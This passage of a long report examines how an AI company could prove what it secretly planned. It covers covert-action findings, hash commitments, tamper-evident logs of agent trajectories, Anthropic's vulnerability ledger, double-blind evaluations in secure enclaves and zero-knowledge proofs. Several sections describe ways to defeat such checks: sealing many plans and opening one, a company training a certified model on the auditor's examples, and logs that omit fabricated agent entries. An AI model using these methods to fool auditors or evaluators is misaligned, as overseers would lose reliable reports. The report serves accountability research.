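In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and banned retroactive ones. A later president could have withdrawn it, so Congress moved to put the rules into law. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the first bill in November 1990. It would have treated asking a foreign government to carry out a covert action as a covert action in itself, and he feared this would inhibit diplomats. Congress changed that passage, and the new law took effect in August 1991. It replaced Hughes-Ryan and responded closely to what had gone wrong.

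| Iran-Contra | Rule since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Reagan signed a finding after the shipment | A finding cannot authorise anything that has already happened |
| Officials could claim that the president had approved something aloud | The president must approve in writing, or, in an emergency, have a record made at once and a finding written within 48 hours |
| The White House held the only signed copy | The chairman of each intelligence committee gets a signed copy |
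| White House staff and private citizens ran much of the operation | The rules cover the whole government, and a finding must name the agencies involved and say whether outsiders will take part |
| The duty to inform Congress fell on the CIA director and agency heads, and Reagan told the director not to | The duty falls on the president personally |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explains that a finding must name "identifiable" foreign policy objectives so that officials work them out beforehand instead of inventing them later. The committee also deleted an opening clause from the 1980 law that some people had read as letting the president ignore the rest of the law.

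The law still leaves a large gap, because a president can start an operation without telling anyone in Congress and report it "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define.

In 2010 Congress dealt with the opposite problem, secrets that stay with the eight forever. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must now explain to the eight in writing why the other committee members were left out. Within 180 days the president must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight new reasons for withholding it. Meanwhile, the president must tell the other members that the finding exists and give them a general description of it. In Pozen's terms, this turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because those members know there is something to ask about. The president must also keep a record of who received each finding and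 when.

### What the eight can do

The eight cannot stop an operation. They can object to the president in private, and an administration would hesitate to go ahead if all eight objected. They can also try to cut off the money. The CIA usually pays for new operations from a reserve that Congress refills every year, so the eight could persuade the committees not to refill it, but they would have to tell the committees about the operation.

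It is unclear whether the eight members may inform their colleagues. The sponsors of the 1980 law said that the eight would decide when to do so, and expected the committees to write procedures for it. The committees' rules do not seem to contain any. Members of Congress say the executive branch insisted on any procedures that do exist.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service complain that the eight members of Congress may not write anything down, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with other members of their committees. They cannot object in public either, because the information is classified. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, about a secret surveillance programme. The programme wasn't a covert action, but officials restricted the briefings in much the same way. Rockefeller wrote Cheney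 a letter by hand, saying that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, and kept a sealed copy. The public learned of the letter more than two years later, after a newspaper had exposed the programme.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the eight members can take their concerns straight to the president and use Congress's control of spending. Both are real powers, but they are hard to use for someone who has heard a complicated programme described once, without notes or an adviser. The eight may also make an operation they do not understand look legitimate, because an administration can truthfully say that it informed Congress.

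### A finding for an AI company

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for findings at AI companies. Kokotajlo prefers much wider openness, and existing laws that require AI companies to report to regulators mostly concern safety. A version for Ostler would need at least four things.

The first is a duty to write the plan down. Ostler's chief executive and board would have to sign a statement of any important aim that they were keeping from the public. Brockman's private notes and Kaplan's roadmap existed because the people who wrote them found them useful. Under a legal duty, not having a document would itself be an offence.

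Ostler would also have to sign at a fixed moment. For a covert action, the president must approve before any agency may spend money on it. Ostler's third step requires no spending, so a similar rule would not set a moment for signing. The law on covert action may help here too, since it lists the kinds of change that a president must report after approving an operation, including large new spending and a serious risk to life. A list for AI companies might include withdrawing the strongest system from sale, or adopting an aim that conflicts with a public promise. Ostler's board would still be the first to decide whether there was a conflict, and it would have a strong incentive to say there was none.

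The people who read an AI company's secret plan would have to be chosen by someone other than the company. Of the eight members of Congress briefed on the most sensitive covert operations, four always belong to the party opposing the president, which gives them a motive to look for trouble. A competitor would have the same motive at Ostler but would steal the plan, so legislators or regulators are better candidates, if they can bring a lawyer and a technical expert. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already reads the company's full safety roadmap, but the roadmap leaves out what the company plans to build or sell.

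The readers would also need some power to act on their concerns. Congress can refuse to pay for an operation, but Ostler gets its money from customers and investors. The readers might instead be able to delay a step for a few months, or to tell a larger group if the company ignored them. Without such powers they could only object, as Rockefeller did.

Such a system would answer the first two of the six questions well. Several people would hold signed copies from a known date, so Ostler could not backdate its plan or quietly remove the third step. A signature also helps with the question of whether the leaders really followed the plan, because it ties them to the text and makes it harder to blame a subordinate. But the January finding suggests that they may sign something more flattering than the truth.

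The system is weakest at ensuring that presidents disclose every finding. The eight members of Congress see only the findings a president sends them, and cannot tell if one is missing. Even a six-year investigation with legal powers did not produce a complete record of Iran-Contra. Checking whether a plan was carried out is almost as hard. Presidents must report significant changes and failures, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine how well they have complied with even the rules for notifying the eight.

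A company's plan differs most from a covert action on the question about public statements. Congress allows presidents to hide the American role from the public, so its committees are not responsible for making the public account true. If the readers of Ostler's plan worked on the same terms, they would learn that its website was misleading customers and have to keep that secret too.

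## Sealed envelopes and published hashes

Congress can check a covert action only by reading about it, but a company may not trust any reader with its plans. It can instead commit to the wording of a plan now and reveal it later. Scientists did this long before computers, usually to get credit for a discovery they weren't ready to share.

### Anagrams and sealed notes

In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv* in a book about instruments for observing the sun. Two years later he explained that they spelled the Latin *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it. If a rival had published the law in between, Hooke could have unscrambled the letters to show that he had it first. The same book contained an anagram about the ideal shape of an arch. Hooke never published the solution,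 which appeared only after his death in 1703.

The trouble with anagrams is that the same letters can fit more than one sentence. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of 37 letters. He meant that Saturn was triple, because he had seen its rings without recognising them. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same 37 letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars, and thought that Galileo had discovered them. A less honest Galileo could have waited to see which discovery held up and then picked his sentence. (Mars does have two moons, which an astronomer found in 1877.)

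The French Academy of Sciences has a sturdier method. Since the eighteenth century it has accepted sealed notes, recorded their arrival dates and kept them unopened. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving as a soldier at the front in Lorraine, sent one to the academy in Paris. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in. The academy opened his note in May 2000, with his family's consent, and mathematicians found that he had worked out important parts of a theory of random motion that Kiyosi Itô developed independently later in the 1940s. Nobody had reason to doubt the date or the wording, because the academy had held the envelope for sixty years.

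Doeblin's note is only as trustworthy as the academy that kept it. Hooke didn't need to trust anyone with his secret, but his anagram committed him to his words less firmly than a sealed envelope would have. Cryptography now lets people commit to their exact words without a trusted keeper.

### How a hash seals a plan

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Russ Cox explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) that a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same fingerprint. If someone tells you the hash of a file they promise to send, they can't send a different file later without your noticing.

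To seal its memo to the board, Ostler would publish a commitment:

C = H(r, m)

Here m is the memo, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. Ostler publishes C and keeps r and m secret. To open the commitment, it publishes r and m, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with C.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the two properties that a commitment needs. A commitment must be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about the memo, and binding, meaning that Ostler cannot open C to a different memo.

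The plan's secrecy depends on r. Suppose Ostler hashed only the sentence "We will stop selling our strongest system in March 2028." A competitor who suspected something of the kind could write a sentence for every combination of ten products, ten things Ostler might do to them and 120 months. An ordinary computer could hash all 12,000 sentences in less than a second and look for a match. Longer documents are harder to guess, but many memos follow a template. If Ostler hashed the sentence together with an r of 256 random bits, the competitor would also have to guess which of about 10^77 numbers Ostler had used.

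Binding also requires fixing the length of r in advance. Otherwise, Ostler can move the boundary between the random number and the memo. If it had sealed "Never stop selling access", it could claim that "Never" was part of r and that its plan was to "stop selling access". A rule that r is always 32 bytes long prevents this.

Hash functions also become less secure over time, which matters for a plan that may stay sealed for decades. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers had broken it by 2017. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. OpenAI says the findings do not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards relies entirely on hash functions, so the commonly used ones are probably safe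 for now. While its old hash function is still secure, a company could use a newer one to hash its file together with its old commitment.

The strength of the evidence for the date depends on where Ostler publishes C. A hash on Ostler's own website is weak evidence, because Ostler could add it today and label it 2024. A hash in a newspaper, a court filing or a mailing list with thousands of subscribers is much stronger evidence. A hash published in 2017 would have established the date of Brockman's notes, which depends partly on his own testimony. A hash would also have helped Yudkowsky, whose admirers could find no written record of his prediction about Anthropic's safety policy.

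### Eight plans in eight envelopes

A company can follow all these instructions and still mislead people, by sealing several plans and opening only the one that came true.

Suppose outsiders can think of eight things Ostler might do with its strongest system in 2028, such as selling it to everybody, selling it only to governments or keeping it, and they consider all eight equally likely. In 2026 Ostler seals a plan naming one of the eight. In 2028 it keeps the system for itself, opens the commitment and shows that this was the plan it sealed.

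Ostler may have followed a plan it settled in 2026, in which case it was certain to have sealed the course it later took. Or it may have improvised and sealed one of the eight courses at random, in which case it had a one in eight chance of sealing the right one. A match is therefore eight times as likely if Ostler had a plan, so an outsider should multiply the odds of a real plan by eight. Someone who first thought a real plan was 20% likely, or odds of one to four, should now think the odds are two to one.

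If Ostler sealed all eight plans, one was bound to match its later actions whether it was planning or improvising, so opening that one should not change anyone's mind about which it was doing.

| Plans sealed | Chance that one fits by luck | Odds multiplied by | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 8 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | Certain | 1 | 20% |

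Outsiders can work this out only if they know how many plans Ostler sealed, because it could post eight hashes under eight names on eight websites and later mention just one. They also have to judge how surprising the plan was. If outsiders had already been 90% sure in 2021 that Anthropic would build bigger models, sealing that part of Kaplan's roadmap would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.1.

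One fix is to give each period a single numbered slot. Ostler would publish exactly one hash on the first day of each quarter, in one agreed place, and hashes published elsewhere would not count. If the plan had not changed, Ostler would seal the same memo again with a new random number, so nobody could tell from the hash whether the plan had changed. A company that correctly named its choice among eight courses in three unrelated decisions in a row would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512.

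The other fix is to require the company to open every commitment by a set date. Ostler could still seal eight plans, but in 2030 it would have to show all eight, and everyone would see that seven contradicted the one it had boasted about. Outsiders should treat any commitment left unopened past the deadline as a bad sign. A serious scheme would probably use both slots and a deadline, because slots would stop Ostler from sealing several alternative plans at once, and a deadline would stop it from hiding the quarters in which it was wrong. Someone outside the company has to insist on either rule, since a company that wants to choose its story has no reason to volunteer.

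### The sealed message on LessWrong

A small version of this dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Each 26 September, some members mark Petrov Day, named after Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. The site had often marked the day with a button that could take down its front page. Around Petrov Day in 2022, one user posted the hash of a hidden message and later declined to say what the message was.

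He explained that he had never promised to reveal the message and thought there was perhaps a 1% chance that keeping quiet would turn out to be useful. Another user replied that in future he would suspect the author of sharing information selectively. The critic thought that if the message had turned out to be impressive, its author would have revealed it without mentioning that he had been ready to keep it secret.

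The author answered that he had written the message for a situation that never arose, not as a prediction, and only wanted to be able to prove that he had thought about the situation beforehand. He compared it with an online document that records when it was edited. Someone could write many such documents and show only the best one, whereas a single public hash shows that there was only one. He also gave the example of a man who writes himself a policy for a future situation and publishes its hash among many others. The man can't prove that he didn't also write the opposite policy, but he can prove that he had considered the situation, which is sometimes enough. The author agreed to label such messages more clearly in future.

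The author and the critic were each right about a different claim. If a company only wants to show that it had thought about an emergency before it happened, opening one commitment among many is enough. A regulator might reasonably accept that as evidence that Ostler had once considered what to do if somebody stole its model. If the company wants to show what it had decided, the unopened hashes matter, and the critic's suspicion is sensible. The author did mention an option that requires neither publication nor blind trust. He could have shown the message to someone other members trusted, who would then have told them whether it was reasonable.

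### A log that can only grow

A company might want to seal a running log of its decisions, or of everything its AI systems do, and such a log could contain millions of entries. Publishing a hash for each entry would be clumsy. If Ostler instead published a single hash of the whole log, it would have to reveal the whole log to prove the contents of any one entry.

A hash tree solves this. For a log with eight entries, Ostler hashes each entry together with a separate random number, which gives eight hashes. It then hashes these in pairs to get four, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single hash called the root. It publishes only the root.

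To prove later that the sixth entry was in the log, Ostler reveals that entry, its random number, and three hashes: the hash of the fifth entry, the combined hash of the seventh and eighth, and the combined hash of the first four. A reader hashes the sixth entry with its random number, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The other seven entries stay secret.

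A log of a million entries has 20 levels, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is 1,048,576. Proving that an entry belongs to the log takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

The same structure can show that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. When the log grows, Ostler publishes a new root, and at most a few dozen hashes are needed to prove that the new log begins with the old one. Web browsers already rely on this. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, organisations that issue the certificates identifying websites record them in public logs, which Google's Chrome checks. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents, puts the number of certificates protected in the billions.

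A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show a different one to each reader. Cox points out that it would then have to maintain both logs forever, since every later root it shows a reader must agree with what that reader has seen. Two readers who compared roots would catch it at once, so regulators, journalists and competitors would need to save the roots and compare them now and then.

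Trees also make it easier to hide several plans behind one hash. Ostler could put all eight of its plans for 2028 into a tree, publish the root and later open only the plan that came true. The proof would contain three extra hashes, and readers should ask whether those cover other plans.

### What the rhythm of a log gives away

AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and developers call the full record of one such task a trajectory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, considered sealing trajectories so that a company could prove after an incident that the record it showed was real and complete. He discussed this in a collection of short posts that opens with the question *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*.

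He suggested that a company could publish hashes of its internal trajectories almost as they happened. It would have to announce this in advance and let an outside party confirm that the logging worked as described. Even then, he thought critics might accuse the company of patiently planting a false trajectory. He stressed that he was not proposing that companies do this, partly because the hashes might reveal other things.

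Someone asked what published hashes could reveal beyond the number of trajectories, which the company could disguise by also publishing hashes of random text. Adler worried that competitors could learn from the total over time how much work a company's AI was doing. They could also learn from the pattern within a day or a week how far the agents depended on people, because the number of trajectories would dip when staff went home. He also felt that a company is generally safer saying less, since it may not foresee what others can work out. If the hash function ever failed, a public archive of sealed trajectories would become a valuable target.

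Another reply, with some help from ChatGPT, proposed a neater design. The company would publish a commitment to its whole log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened, so the commitments wouldn't reveal how much it logged or when. To disclose an incident, it would open a short stretch of the log along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. At 32 bytes each, the 1,728,000 daily commitments would take up about 55 megabytes, a trivial amount for a company with data centres.

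Plans need far fewer entries, but their timing can be more revealing. If Ostler sealed a plan only when it made a change, anyone could infer from an extra hash in the week after a competitor's launch that the board had reacted. Publishing a hash on a fixed quarterly date removes that clue as well. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly regard dates as sensitive, since they withheld the exact dates of their discoveries in cryptography as well as their methods.

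### The vulnerabilities that Anthropic sealed

No AI company appears to have published the hash of a strategic plan, a board memo or its internal agent logs. The closest example is Anthropic's record of security flaws. The company uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software and reports them privately to the maintainers. Publishing a flaw before they fix it would help attackers.

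In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them not yet fixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recognised that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of documents describing several flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They note in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

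In May the company extended this into a public ledger, which contained 7,349 hashes by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw to the maintainers. When the time allowed for a fix runs out, it reveals the project and the type of flaw and usually publishes the full text, so that anyone can recompute the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it. The list does not include a random number. This is probably harmless here, since an attacker would have to guess the whole report word for word, but if a company hashed a one-sentence plan this way, outsiders could discover it by hashing likely sentences until one matched.

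Anthropic never removes a hash, which is the right rule, but it may withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because the flaw was already known. The public then sees only a crossed-out hash. This is reasonable for software flaws, but in a ledger of plans, a company could use the same rule to withdraw every plan that had not come true.

Anthropic takes the "Date committed" for each entry from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day on which it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash was listed by a given date, an outsider needs somebody else's copy of the ledger. One independent record is *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that an Oracle engineer sent to a security mailing list on 23 May, the day after the ledger's launch. It gives the number of entries as 1,611 but doesn't include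 the hashes, so it confirms the size of the ledger that day but not its contents.

The promise to open entries on time was harder to keep than the promise not to delete them. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws had passed the 90-day mark and were still sealed, with 168 more due within a month. He could count them only because Anthropic had put them on a public list. He also found that Anthropic's policy gave several different periods and allowed exceptions, which made it hard to say when an entry was late. A company that sealed its plans would need one plainly worded deadline that it could not extend alone.

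### Entries that never reach the log

A hash can reveal later changes to a record, but not whether the record was true or complete to begin with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks every link after it. The software running an AI agent kept such a log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications, and the chain detected none of them, since a false entry can be hashed just like a true one. A separate log kept outside that software detected all 28.

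Designers of sealed logs usually acknowledge the logs' limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a sealed log for AI agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder cannot record events that never reach it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if a company runs the log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company.

An outside log works well for AI agents because their actions pass through computers, where someone else can install a recorder. But Ostler's directors can agree on the third step over dinner, and then the only outside records would be other people's emails, notes and memories, like the CIA's copy of the finding that Poindexter tore up.

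If Ostler had sealed its memo in 2026 and opened it in 2029, the hash would show everyone that the memo existed in 2026 and that nobody had changed it since. It would not show whether the board had meant the memo, whether there was a second one, or whether Ostler did what the first one said. The directors might have sealed a respectable plan to show the public and followed another, as Reagan's staff nearly did when they left the hostages out of a finding. And until Ostler opened the memo, nobody outside could compare it with the company's public promises.

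A numbered hash would still give a court or a regulator a specific document to demand. Lawyers could ask Ostler for whatever it sealed in the second quarter of 2026 and use the hash to check that they had received the right file. But Ostler might answer that it had lost the file or the random number. The hash would not help then, because nobody can rebuild the memo from it. The French academy still had Doeblin's note sixty years after his death because it had kept the paper itself. A company's sealed plans would need similar safekeeping, with an encrypted copy held by someone the company could not order to delete it.

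## The test of a Google model in which neither side saw the other's secrets

Outsiders can learn nothing from a sealed plan until its owner opens it. On 27 August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test that let outsiders learn something about a secret without seeing it. Google put one of its AI models into a locked-down computer, an outside evaluator put in a set of test questions, and the computer ran a program that both had approved. The test used a model rather than a plan, but other researchers have proposed using the same kind of computer to read confidential documents.

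### Two secrets

Evaluators test a model by sending it questions, known as prompts, and grading the answers. They want to hide the prompts from the developer, because a model that has trained on them scores better than it should. A developer can train on them by accident, if someone adds old logs to the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the test, cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

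Most evaluators query a company's model over the internet, so the company receives the prompts in plain text and can only promise not to keep them. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but then it would have to trust the evaluator to protect its most valuable files. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given outsiders the weights of a leading model to keep a set of questions secret.

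The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator in the first test. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. Its prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Both evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined for computing on other people's private data.

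### What a secure enclave guarantees

A cloud company can normally look at anything its customers run on its machines, and could secretly run a different program from the one they asked for. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so somebody who opened the machine and read that memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

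Users find out which program is running through attestation. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing control to that layer, and the chip signs the result:

attestation = Sign(hash of the software, n)

Here n is a random number the user has just generated, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compile it and compute the expected hash. The signed report also contains a new public key, so only that enclave can decrypt what the user then sends.

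Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat this arrangement. Users also have to trust the manufacturer's firmware, which is secret.

These guarantees protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. That is easy if both can read the program. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer, without revealing their fortunes, can check that an enclave is running a program that compares two numbers, prints the richer one's name and shuts down. But Google couldn't show AVERI its program, because the code that runs a model contains trade secrets. An evaluator's grading code may contain some too.

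The design therefore lets each side black out passages of its code, while a program checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. An evaluator could then approve a passage without reading it, because nothing in it could send the prompts anywhere.

### The test step by step

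Trask and colleagues divide a double-blind test into seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and grading code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the prompts to practise on.
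5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, with any passages blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

For the AVERI test, the enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. Google sent its weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. The public learned how the method works, but nobody published a score for the model.

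### Where the test fell short of the design

In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". All three also worked on the technical report, which is more careful.

The most serious shortfall was that some of Google's hidden code went unchecked. Google's engineers judged it too much work to rebuild the model's software entirely from public components, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the checking program could not compare all of it with the list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Because the list was what made it safe to approve code without reading it, AVERI had to rely on Google's good faith for some of the code.

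Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but cannot compile an identical copy, because Google's build process uses private keys.

There is some doubt about the chip too. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) noted in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that chips like the H100, unlike ordinary processors, could not keep data confidential in their own memory, so operators had to isolate them by other means. Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

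None of this suggests that Google looked at the other side's secrets. It had little reason to cheat on a private test of a small, cheap model that was more than a year old. The test shows that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, which nobody had done before. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one of them wanted to cheat.

The method also has to work on larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, and they would have to encrypt the data they pass to each other. Trask and colleagues call this the next milestone.

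The bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, although that figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements in 2023. An earlier trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had already suggested the same bottleneck. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and the test had five rows of public biology data. The computation took just over a minute.

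AVERI took no payment from Google, according to MINT Research. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed audits in which evaluators could send prompts and also examine and adjust what happens inside a model while it runs in an enclave, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting and worked with the think tank.

### Proofs that give nothing else away

An enclave's security depends on the chip manufacturer keeping its keys safe. A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, relies on mathematics instead.

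Suppose Ostler knows how to colour a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, and wants to prove this without showing the colouring. It swaps the colours at random, so that red might become blue, and publishes a commitment to each region's colour. A doubter picks one border, and Ostler opens the commitments for the two regions it separates. The doubter sees two different colours but learns nothing else about the colouring, because Ostler swaps the colours again before every round.

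If Ostler has no valid colouring, at least one border separates two regions of the same colour. On a map with 20 borders, the doubter has at least a one in 20 chance of finding it in each round. A cheat would survive 200 rounds about once in 28,500 attempts.

Cryptographers can turn any exact calculation into a proof of this kind. Ostler could seal its memo to the board and prove that the memo has fewer than 5,000 words, that the chairman signed it digitally, or that the phrase "stop selling" never appears. These proofs would be of limited use. A board could avoid the phrase by writing "wind down external access", for example. A regulator wants to know whether the memo contradicts the website, and nobody can write "contradicts" as an exact calculation.

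A language model can judge such things, and in principle a company could prove that a particular model gave a particular answer about a hidden memo, but the process would be slow. Duddu and He (2026) report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that running language models under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 300 seconds per token, a model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens would need about three and a half days per question. Even then, the proof would show only that the model's answer was "no", and that answer might be wrong.

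### How a certified model can cheat

Proofs can mislead even when the mathematics is sound and the question is exact. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a company proves something about a secret model to an auditor. In its running example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. The auditor supplies a set of past claims, and the insurer proves in zero knowledge that its model decides at least 95% of them correctly. The insurer also publishes a commitment to the model, so customers can later check that it has not switched models.

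The insurer can defeat this if it sees the auditor's claims first. It puts them into its training data with the correct decisions, then adds invented claims almost identical to each one, all marked "deny". The model learns to decide the auditor's claims correctly and to deny nearly everything else. The insurer then proves that it trained the model properly on its data and that the model passes.

Luck and colleagues tried versions of this attack on six public datasets. In one case, a model certified as more than 99% accurate was less than 30% accurate on fresh examples from the same source. Standard statistical tests did not detect the forged training data, because the attacker could add extra copies of the auditor's examples until the two sets looked alike. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes was correct, but it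 certified only how the model had behaved on one set of examples, and an auditor also wants to know how it behaves on others.

The remedy is to change the order. The company commits to its model first, and only then does the auditor draw the test examples at random. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws n fresh claims and allows a margin d, so that the model passes if its errors on the sample stay below 5% + d. The chance that a model with a true error rate above 5% + 2d will pass is then at most

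2e^(−2nd²)

With 10,000 claims and a margin of two percentage points, a model whose true error rate is above 9% would pass less than once in 1,400 attempts.

Google's test dealt with the same problem by keeping the prompts hidden throughout. But Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. The insurer's commitment provides that check.

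The order matters for plans as well. Ostler should seal its memo before it hears the regulator's questions, because otherwise it could write a memo to suit them. It could still refuse to answer a question, but the regulator would notice.

### AI readers for confidential documents

Checking the meaning of a hidden document without a human reader requires a language model, and language models run quickly in an enclave. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this.

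Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, start from an old problem in economics. An inventor has to describe an idea in order to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Their solution is for each side to send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent explains the idea, and the buyer's agent assesses it and offers a price. If both agree, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together. If not, it deletes everything. (The name combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.)

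They accept that people sometimes break into enclaves, so they calculate how valuable a secret can safely be. The inventor splits the secret between enclaves run by different companies, so that k of them would have to cheat together to read it. If each cheat has a probability p of being caught, and a penalty C applies when any of them is, the secret is safe up to a value of

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

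With three companies, a 50% chance of catching each one and a $10 million penalty, the limit is $210 million. If that chance falls to 10%, the limit falls to about $11 million. An AI company's plans for its strongest system could easily be worth more than either amount.

The proposal by Shumailov and colleagues is closer to checking a plan. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' passwords safely, but the business doesn't want to show anyone its systems. The regulator and the business agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, and "YES" and "NO" as the only possible outputs. The model reads the code and the database in a sealed environment and retains nothing afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues call this a trusted capable model environment, and say existing technology can provide only part of what it needs.

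They also showed why a language model is a poor substitute for an exact proof. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check a thousand colourings like the one on Ostler's map, and it was right 35% of the time. It did better when they asked it to write a program to check them. Newer models are far more capable, but a short program still does this job perfectly with very little computation.

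Two groups have built working readers. Duddu and He's prototype answers questions about a confidential document, such as whether the symptoms in a patient's notes are consistent with angina. They found that an enclave alone was not enough, because the model's answers could reveal private details. So they trained the model to resist attempts to extract those details, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing something sensitive.

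The other prototype comes from a post titled *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. Both sides sign a list of steps, an openly available model in an enclave carries them out, and a log records what happened but not the data. In the demonstration, an AI company may ask only how many of a user's chats concern work and how many are personal. The system isn't yet secure, since anyone can log in as either side and see the other's data.

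| System | Secrets it has handled | State |
|---|---|---|
| The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A company's model and unpublished prompts | Two tests in 2026 |
| Duddu and He's document reader | Test documents | Prototype |
| *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* | Demonstration chats | Prototype, not secure |
| Shumailov and colleagues' sealed model | None | Proposal with a small experiment |
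| Stephenson and colleagues' negotiating agents | None | Economic model |

No AI company appears to have let such a reader loose on its strategic plans.

### Twenty answers about Ostler's memo

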